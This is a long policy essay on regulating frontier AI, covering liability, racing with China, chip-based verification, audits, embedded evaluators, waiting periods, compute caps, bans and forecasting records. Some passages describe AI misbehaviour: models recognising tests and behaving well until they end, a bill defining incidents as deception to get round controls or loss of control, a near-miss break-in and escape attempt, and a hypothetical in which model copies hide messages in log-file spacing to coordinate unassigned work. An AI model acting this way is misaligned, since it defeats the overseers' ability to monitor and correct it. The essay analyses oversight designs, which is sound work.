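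Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the extinction half of this calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but AGI has no comparable cases, and forecasters' personal estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A forecaster who thinks the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point will give the opposite advice to one who thinks it lowers the risk by a thousandth of a point, and neither has data that would persuade the other. This is a fair objection to precise figures, but it applies equally to claims that the risk is too small to matter.

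The figure of 6 million lives is just as open to doubt, because delaying a frontier model by a year may not delay cures by a year. According to Kapoor and his colleagues, people often respond to predictions that superintelligence will soon cure nearly everything by saying that clinical trials take up more of the time than drug discovery does. They treat this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs. Until someone finds them, many new drug candidates would have to wait for trials anyway, so slowing frontier AI by six months would delay treatments by much less than six months.

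Anyone who defends AI by pointing to slow adoption has to accept that slowing frontier development does relatively little harm in the short run. Delay does the most harm when a rule keeps an existing, useful tool from people who need it, and less when it slows the training of the next model while hospitals are still learning to use the last one.

Rules can also speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid, and the Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones, which gave businesses the certainty they needed to start using them. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, makes a similar claim about frontier AI: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* warns against stifling the industry but accepts action on national security and acute problems such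 as deepfake fraud. It recommends that lawmakers go no further, to leave as much room for experiment as possible.

### What existing law already reaches

Under permissionless innovation, developers must still obey existing law. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in April 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

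That test applies to any technology. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Because the test covers practices "likely to cause" injury, the agency can also act before anyone is injured, provided it knows about the practice. But it may not know what a developer is doing internally, and it protects consumers, who may have no dealings with an unreleased model.

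Negligence law reaches further, because it requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, including strangers in many cases. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, or

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

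Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. The law has long been unclear on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

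General law has two advantages over a special AI statute. Nobody has to define AGI, and judges can apply an old standard of care to a danger that no legislator imagined. A company also can't rewrite that standard when a launch is approaching.

Britain tried a version of this approach, which Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The government asked existing regulators to govern the uses of AI with a light touch and avoided regulating the technology itself. In 2021 it acknowledged that regulators might contradict one another or duplicate work. ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 raised a more basic doubt about whether rules on use were enough for such general systems. Britain set up an institute to monitor the risks. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. They recommend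 a flexible regulator for advanced AI development and would leave many uses to existing agencies.

General law is least useful when the damage is too large to pay for. The hypothetical $1 trillion company described earlier could cause $50 trillion in damage, but its owners had no financial reason to buy the $6 billion precaution. That precaution would have saved other people far more than it cost, so the company was careless under the 1947 formula to skip it. A court applying the formula could still recover at most 2 percent of the damage, and after an extinction there would be no court.

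Liability is also hard to prove, for small harms as well as large ones. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed. If they could do so only half the time, the developer would expect to pay for only half the damage. A judge can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but only after somebody learns of it and persuades the judge that it is dangerous. Proposals to repair these gaps with compulsory insurance or new kinds of liability are proposals for new guardrails.

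### Would binding rules hand the lead to China?

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). The Manhattan Institute likewise considers an American lead in frontier AI decisive for national security. Amodei, who wants binding rules, agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

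The objection succeeds only if American developers have a lead, safety rules use up a significant part of it, and Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead is small. Moonshot is already close behind or level, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect adversaries to match frontier capabilities within months.

The more rules slow developers down, the faster they would use up a lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep advancing at their current pace. A rule that makes the Americans 10 percent slower would eliminate the lead in five years, and one that halves their speed would eliminate it in one. The loss would be slower if Chinese developers depend on copying American methods, since there would then be less to copy. Testing and reporting rules are therefore hard to oppose on these grounds, but a long pause by one country is risky. The risk is greater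 if AI research is starting to accelerate itself, because even a brief advantage could then grow.

Rules for American companies also leave a gap no matter who is ahead. If Moonshot publishes a dangerous model's weights, an American criminal can download them. A rule that applies to every product in a market is no better at preventing such downloads, but it distorts competition less. The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU wherever they are based, so it doesn't favour a Chinese developer over a European one there.

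Safety rules may matter less than chips in deciding who leads in AI. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, a critical article about the head of Nvidia, argues that chips determine who is ahead. The United States has been tightening its chip controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If chips are decisive, the United States can require its own developers to be careful and protect their lead with chip controls. Amodei proposes this combination, along with coordination with China on safety. Kapoor and Narayanan think export controls do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because published models are close behind the best private ones. Both views could be right, because a few months' lead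 may be valuable in a race but almost useless to a hospital trying to repair its defences.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These plans are not yet law, and the announcement doesn't show that China would hold back a model that was ahead of its rivals. But it weakens the assumption that only Western developers will face rules.

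Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every government should be expected to want some regulation, because accidents from careless adoption mostly hurt the country that allowed them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, where safety fears produced a backlash at home. Their argument excludes military AI and attacks on other countries, and an AI system that escaped its developer wouldn't be confined to one country. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and treats resilience and risk management as central to a competitive national strategy.

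### What an international agreement would have to verify

If neither the United States nor China will slow down alone, they could agree to limits together. They have made a small start. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but each government would choose what to report.

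An agreement to limit training would need evidence that doesn't depend on either side's honesty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, looks for it in the chips. His model is nuclear inspection, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting material to weapons. A similar system for AI could work as follows:

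1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Inspectors follow chips from owner to owner and audit a random sample.
3. Large data centres report how heavily they use their chips, without revealing what they compute.
4. Inspectors send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared training.
5. Inspectors visit data centres to look for tampering and compare what they find with the reports.
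6. A country that refuses inspection can't import more advanced chips.

Random sampling reduces the work of inspecting chips. If a country has diverted 1 percent of its registered chips, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and one who checks 300 has a 95 percent chance, however many chips there are in total. But sampling can't find chips that never entered the registry, so the system depends on recording every chip at the factory.

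Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the nuclear comparison works, because bombs require enriched uranium and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Belfield replies, in effect, that chips are a tighter bottleneck. Each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. His argument is stronger for frontier training, at least while it needs enormous data centres, but Kapoor and Narayanan's is stronger for models that already exist. Anyone can copy such a model's weights, and running a copy takes far less computing than training did. Belfield himself says his proposals would be much less appealing if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made large data centres unnecessary.

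The threat of withholding chips also works only on countries that need to import them, so it would weaken as China learned to make its own. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. A treaty without them might have little effect. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists the Biological Weapons Convention as having limited enforcement mechanisms, whereas the ban on chemical weapons has a permanent organisation behind it.

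Narayanan now considers recursive self-improvement the danger most suitable for regulation, but it is also the one inspectors would learn least about by counting chips. They could tell that a data centre was busy, but not whether people or AI systems were directing the research. To check a limit on recursive self-improvement, they would need to see how a developer makes its decisions. Each government would therefore have to let its rival's inspectors, or a third party both sides trusted, look inside its most valuable companies.

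## What the proposed guardrails would require

An American regulator could get access to Anthropic more easily than a Chinese inspector could, but would initially know almost as little. Every proposed guardrail therefore has to specify who judges whether a model is dangerous, what makes them act, and what a company loses by disobeying. The lightest designs leave most of the judging to private firms licensed by the government, while the strictest ban a whole class of models, so nobody has to judge them individually.

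### Private regulators with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government decides what result it wants and licenses private firms to achieve it. Each developer must hire one of these firms. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how this would work for frontier models. An expert group organised by the government sets mandatory standards and keeps them up to date, and no company can deploy a model until a licensed auditor has approved it.

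Competition should make the auditors quick and inventive, but it may also make them lenient, since the developer chooses and pays them. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies competed for the business of the banks whose mortgage bonds they rated, and gave top grades to many bonds that later defaulted.

The government would find it hard to judge auditors by their results when the accident they are meant to prevent is rare. Suppose one auditor's clients run a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and another's run a 2 percent chance. After five years, the careful auditor has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has a 90 percent chance. Thomas points out that the expert group would need to develop and run its own tests to know whether the auditors' results were valid, so it would end up repeating their work.

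Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has argued for a voluntary version, known as private governance. The government would certify several private bodies, and a developer that joined one would get protection from liability. If one member's lapse led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose that protection, so members would have a reason to watch each other. Thomas objects that the plan also allows small bodies for niche uses, which would have few members to watch each other.

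California has adopted a law related to these ideas. In April, when SB 813 was still a bill, Thomas described it as a plan for a state commission to license "independent verification organizations" that companies could choose to use. Thomas objected that a voluntary scheme can't stop a race, because the developer in the greatest hurry can stay out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in early September, along with a law on registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

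### A self-regulator with an agency above it

Thomas would rather copy how the United States regulates stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to it, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can reject FINRA's rules and hear appeals against its punishments.

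For AI, Congress would create a new agency and require every company above a certain size, which could be measured by computing power, revenue or research spending, to join a self-regulatory body. Thomas would build the body out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that, when Thomas wrote, included every major frontier developer except Musk's xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body.

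The attraction of a regulator like FINRA is that it can change its rules quickly. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. A body overseeing AI with the same powers could replace a test as soon as newer models made it inadequate.

In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must run more tests before releasing it. A developer that released the model without running them could be fined, have the model suspended or, in an extreme case, be banned from the business. If the body failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

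Compulsory membership also solves an antitrust problem. Lau and colleagues report that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, four paying chatbot users sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Brokers can follow common standards without that worry because Congress wrote the arrangement into law.

Common rules stop members from undercutting each other, but they don't make members care about anyone else. A board dominated by developers could agree on precautions that were easy for all of them to follow but too weak to protect the public.

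Something similar happened in finance, where dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide at their customers' expense. After the scandal broke in 1994, the SEC required more diverse governing boards, with seats reserved for the public. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. Thomas expects the AI body's members to be easier to watch but individually more powerful. The design therefore depends on independent directors and an agency that know enough to overrule the industry, but Thomas wants self-regulation because people with that knowledge are scarce in government.

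### Liability and compulsory insurance

One proposal for strengthening liability law is to impose punitive damages for near misses, so that a company pays heavily for a small accident that could have been a large one. This would require a definition of a near miss, which Thomas expects to come from either a statute that soon goes out of date or a slow series of court rulings. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a near miss, but a model's failed attempt to escape might not.

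Compulsory insurance is meant for damage larger than a company could pay for. A developer couldn't operate without a policy, so the insurer would in effect decide which precautions it had to take. The owners of the hypothetical company that could do $50 trillion in damage refused to spend $6 billion on a precaution that would have saved them only $5 billion. If the law made them carry more than $200 billion of cover, halving the 1 percent risk would also cut a fair premium by more than $1 billion, so they would save money by taking the precaution.

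No insurer is likely to sell such a policy. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, a four-hundredth of that sum, and the government provides another tier of coverage above it. Insurers also work from past claims, and there are none for AGI. Thomas finds that in cybersecurity, where data also go out of date quickly, insurers have improved security mainly by getting customers to adopt long-standing measures such as installing updates promptly. A frontier developer already takes most of those measures, but it needs to know how to control a model unlike any before it.

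Amodei wants both liability and regulation. He argues that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His position conflicts with private governance, which offers companies such protection as a reward for joining.

Courts can also issue orders before any harm occurs if a party persuades them to. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeds, a general court will have imposed something close to a licensing requirement.

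### Compulsory tests and audits

The main audit proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put forward on 23 July 2026 with some Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

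The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) matter more than its list of duties. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only for its own work hasn't deployed it. But the bill's rules on incidents can still apply to that model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, finds that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, and loss of control of a model. To count, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

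Two Senate bills would have the government do the testing. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarizes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require developers to give the National Security Agency their models' weights at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this requirement with the White House's voluntary review.

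A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Department of Energy. Its minimum fine would be $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Warner's minimum would come to $36.5 million a year, which a company that can afford to train a frontier model might treat as an ordinary business expense.

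The bills also differ in which models they cover. Hawley and Blumenthal's covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company can calculate that number in advance, but the threshold would exclude a dangerous model trained with less computing. A U.S. Senate (2026) text from Warner's office covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. This definition would cover such a model, but no one would know that the law applied until someone discovered what the model could do.

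All these laws could also require companies to run tests that nobody knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the severe-risk evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that don't exist yet. Without those methods, an audit can establish whether a company did what it said it would do, but not whether that was enough.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

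The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in his September essay would be at the company all the time, unlike an auditor who visits once a year and sees what the company prepares for the visit. They would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. He named METR as an example, and bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. According to Lau and colleagues, Altman promised the same day to match the commitment, while Hassabis and Musk endorsed the essay without announcing similar commitments.

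Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He then asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator working alongside its staff for $80,000 would sooner or later apply for a job there, and wouldn't want to offend the people who make the hiring decision. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, he expects the money to come from Anthropic's investors.

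Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen also sold consulting to Enron, so a frank audit could have lost it both audit and consulting fees. In 2002, Congress responded with a law that barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, required the partners in charge of audits to rotate, and set up a public board to inspect audit firms.

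The same approach could meet most of Karpf's objection. A government agency could charge every frontier developer a levy, use it to pay evaluators well, and assign them to companies. It could bar evaluators from working for a company they had recently assessed, and give them the right to report to the agency without the company's permission. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection for auditors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the developers.

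None of this would increase the number of people who can evaluate a frontier model. Karpf calls AI safety a very small world, and many evaluators would have worked at a developer or have friends who work at one. Bank supervisors have similar problems and are still worth having, but a government shouldn't rely on embedded evaluators as its only source of information.

### Amodei's five principles

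In November 2026 Amodei combined several of these designs in an outline for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what each principle would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and can also block training or use inside the company.
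3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company has to wait before a much more capable model can help to improve future models.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This outline covers more of the company's work than the compulsory testing Amodei asked for in June, because it includes models the company may never release to the public. He wants a defined procedure for using the power to block, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because so little is known about how to measure these risks.

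The wait is the most original part of the proposal. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would limit how quickly one generation of AI can speed up work on the next.

A wait delays research by less than its own length, because research continues with the old model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research *r* times as fast and the company must wait *w* days to use it. In those *w* days, the old model does work that the new one would have done in *w*/*r* days, so each generation of models loses

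*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days. With a 60-day wait and a new model that speeds research up by half, the loss is 20 days, or 120 days over six generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 30 days per generation. The wait therefore holds a company back most when the new model is a big leap, which is also when there is most reason to study it first.

Much more detailed modelling gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, but his estimate isn't independent confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by his organisation.

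Lifland's estimate assumes the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, a company could make many small upgrades and argue that none was significant.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. An initial wait of 60 to 90 days would add less than half a year, so most of the time he wants would have to come from a longer wait or from the fifth principle, which is much less specific. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time.

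Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's modelling suggests that, because other research continues, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, since a delay can lose a company customers without slowing AI much.

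### Licences and limits on computing power

Several of these designs let the government block a model that somebody has found to be dangerous. Licensing differs from them most when the evidence is unclear, because a licensing law keeps a model off the market if the agency can't decide, while a blocking law allows it to be sold.

Congress has mainly considered letting the government block AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators from both parties drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers. The bill would also override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states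 can exceed. Mowshowitz would let Congress override states only on the specific matters that a federal law already covers.

Aguirre proposes a cap on computing power. A regulator could check compliance by measuring how much computing a company uses, through chip records and reports from data centres, without having to judge any particular model. A breach would also be fairly easy to prove.

A fixed cap on computing would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Suppose that each year a developer needs only a third as much computing to get the same result. After two years, a company at the cap could train a model that would have taken nine times the cap at the start. To keep the same limit on what models can do, the regulator would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year, and would soon be regulating universities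 and small companies as well.

Lifland thinks limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking models that reach a given capability without matching improvements in safety. A research cap would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of larger models. But it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from other work on the same chips.

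### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Some supporters of a ban believe that no guardrail could make superintelligence safe. They argue that guardrails depend on people testing a system, watching it, and correcting it when it goes wrong. A system far more capable than its testers might recognise the tests and behave well until they ended. People can also correct a system only if they survive its first serious mistake and still control it afterwards. If both worries are right, better audits or longer waits would only delay disaster, and the only safe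 course is not to build the system until somebody knows how to make it safe.

Lifland comes close to this position. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei opposes a pause and believes developers can make AI safe.

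The two sides disagree about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, and neither can prove its view. But someone who gives the argument for a ban even a one in ten chance of being right has a strong reason to want superintelligence delayed, provided that the delay holds everywhere. A ban in one country wouldn't achieve that, and might leave the decision to a less careful government.

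The boundary of the bill's ban is also a problem. If "precursor" traits include things that current models can do, the law would forbid products that millions of people use, as Reason complains, but if they don't, a company could come very close to superintelligence before breaking the law. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

### Where the American bills stand

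Congress has passed none of these bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same week that three of the Senate's proposals had no timetable for a vote.

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July; no floor vote |
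| Warner's bill on NSA access | Introduced in the Senate |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Introduced in 2025; no vote |
| Kill-switch bills | House version unveiled in July; Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his on 16 September |
| Senate draft with power to block | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Introduced in September; no vote |

In mid-September, Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators negotiating the joint draft could even introduce it before the November elections.

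On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The White House accord was signed the same day.

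Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

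### Early, late or in an unexpected form

Because nobody knows when AGI will come or what it will be like, a guardrail has to work under very different conditions.

| Design | If AGI comes early | If AGI comes late | If it takes an unexpected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | Too few competent auditors | Auditors gain skill but may grow close to their clients | Some auditors may notice what others miss |
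| Supervised self-regulation | Needs a statute, but could start from an existing industry group | Members have years in which to weaken the rules | Can add a new test within days |
| Liability and insurance | Courts are ready; insurers aren't | Claims accumulate and insurers learn from them | Needs no definition of AGI, but usually needs harm |
| Tests and audits | Good methods may not exist yet | Methods improve, or become a formality | Misses whatever nobody thought to test |
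| Embedded evaluators | Companies can admit them immediately | Evaluators may come to think like the staff | Best placed to notice something odd |
| Licensing | An unprepared agency approves or refuses almost blindly | Holds back safe products for years | Can refuse on suspicion, if the statute allows |
| Computing cap | Works at once if AGI needs more than the cap | Needs constant lowering | Fails if AGI needs little computing |
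| Ban | Works only if already in force, and widely | Gives up the most benefits | Depends on the definition |

Embedded evaluators are the safest choice for a government that can do only one thing quickly. They are useful whether AGI comes early or late, and if admitting them turned out to be a mistake, it would waste some money and do little other harm. But they need a regulator with the power to act on their findings. A computing cap or a ban is riskier, since either would do a great deal of good if AGI is near and dangerous, but a great deal of harm if it is distant or easy to control.

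### One model under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a model passes every test its developer and the government know how to run, and the developer starts using it internally. Three weeks later, an engineer notices that copies of the model have been leaving each other messages in the spacing of ordinary log files to divide up work that nobody assigned. Nobody had thought to test for this. The model has done no damage, and the developer plans to release it in two months.

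The model doesn't yet count as deployed under the FRONTIER Act, because no third party has it. Whether the company must report an incident depends on the Act's definitions. Its lawyers could argue that the model deceived nobody, since nobody had told it not to leave messages, and that the company hasn't lost control, since it can still switch the model off. If the company does report an incident, officials will learn of the ability. But *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. The model could go on helping to build its successor.

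A self-regulatory body under Thomas's plan would have no rule about log files either, but it could write one within days. Every member would then have to look for the same behaviour, and the industry would soon know whether it was common. The body could also delay the release. Thomas's examples concern release to the public, though, so Congress would have to give the body explicit authority over internal use. Reporting the behaviour would also reveal a valuable and worrying ability to a board that includes the company's rivals, so the company would have a reason to keep quiet unless the rules punished silence.

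Under Amodei's principles, an embedded evaluator could read the same logs as the engineer and would probably hear about the messages within days. The model would still be in its waiting period, so it wouldn't be working on its successor. The evaluator could tell the agency, which could block internal use as well as release if it judged the risk unacceptable. The agency would have to judge behaviour that nobody had seen before and that might be harmless. The company would have at least five more weeks of the waiting period to investigate. If the messages had first appeared on day 100, a 90-day wait would have been over, and the model might already have helped to design its successor.

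## How well AGI's timing and effects have been predicted

The argument for setting rules in advance depends on AGI being hard to predict, and forecasters' track record is now large enough to show how hard it is. They have tried to predict how capable AI will be on average, when it will pass a threshold such as AGI, and what a particular model will be able or inclined to do. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others, just as a climatologist can forecast a region's rainfall over a decade without knowing which day the river will flood.

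### Average capability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary. As Globaia explains, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only the gaps between scores are informative.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then the best score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. Epoch used data from 1 September 2026 to project a best score of 168 by 12 November, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-holder. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

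Fable 5.2 was therefore about 6 points above the trend, at the top of the range. At 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", and Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average. GPT-6 Astra had also scored above the trend, at 169 when the trend was at about 166. Two scores in a row above the trend could be the start of an acceleration, but they would also occur a quarter of the time by chance if each new model were equally likely to score above or below it.

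A better reason for caution is that the trend has already sped up once. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 would have predicted a score of about 146, which OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds a smaller one in October 2024 in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Extrapolation has worked well while the pace was steady, but it did not predict the acceleration.

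Progress may also have sped up inside Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal models had gained about 29 points a year on a similar index since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on METR's assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the published report omits the evidence for this, so outsiders can't check it.

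### Arrival dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland belongs to, publishes its revisions and grades its own predictions, so its record is unusually easy to follow. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the single most likely year for AGI, though the forecasters' medians are somewhat later |
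| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. This is easier to reach than a superhuman AI researcher, the threshold described earlier at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. The rows therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the forecasts clearly moved later and then earlier again.

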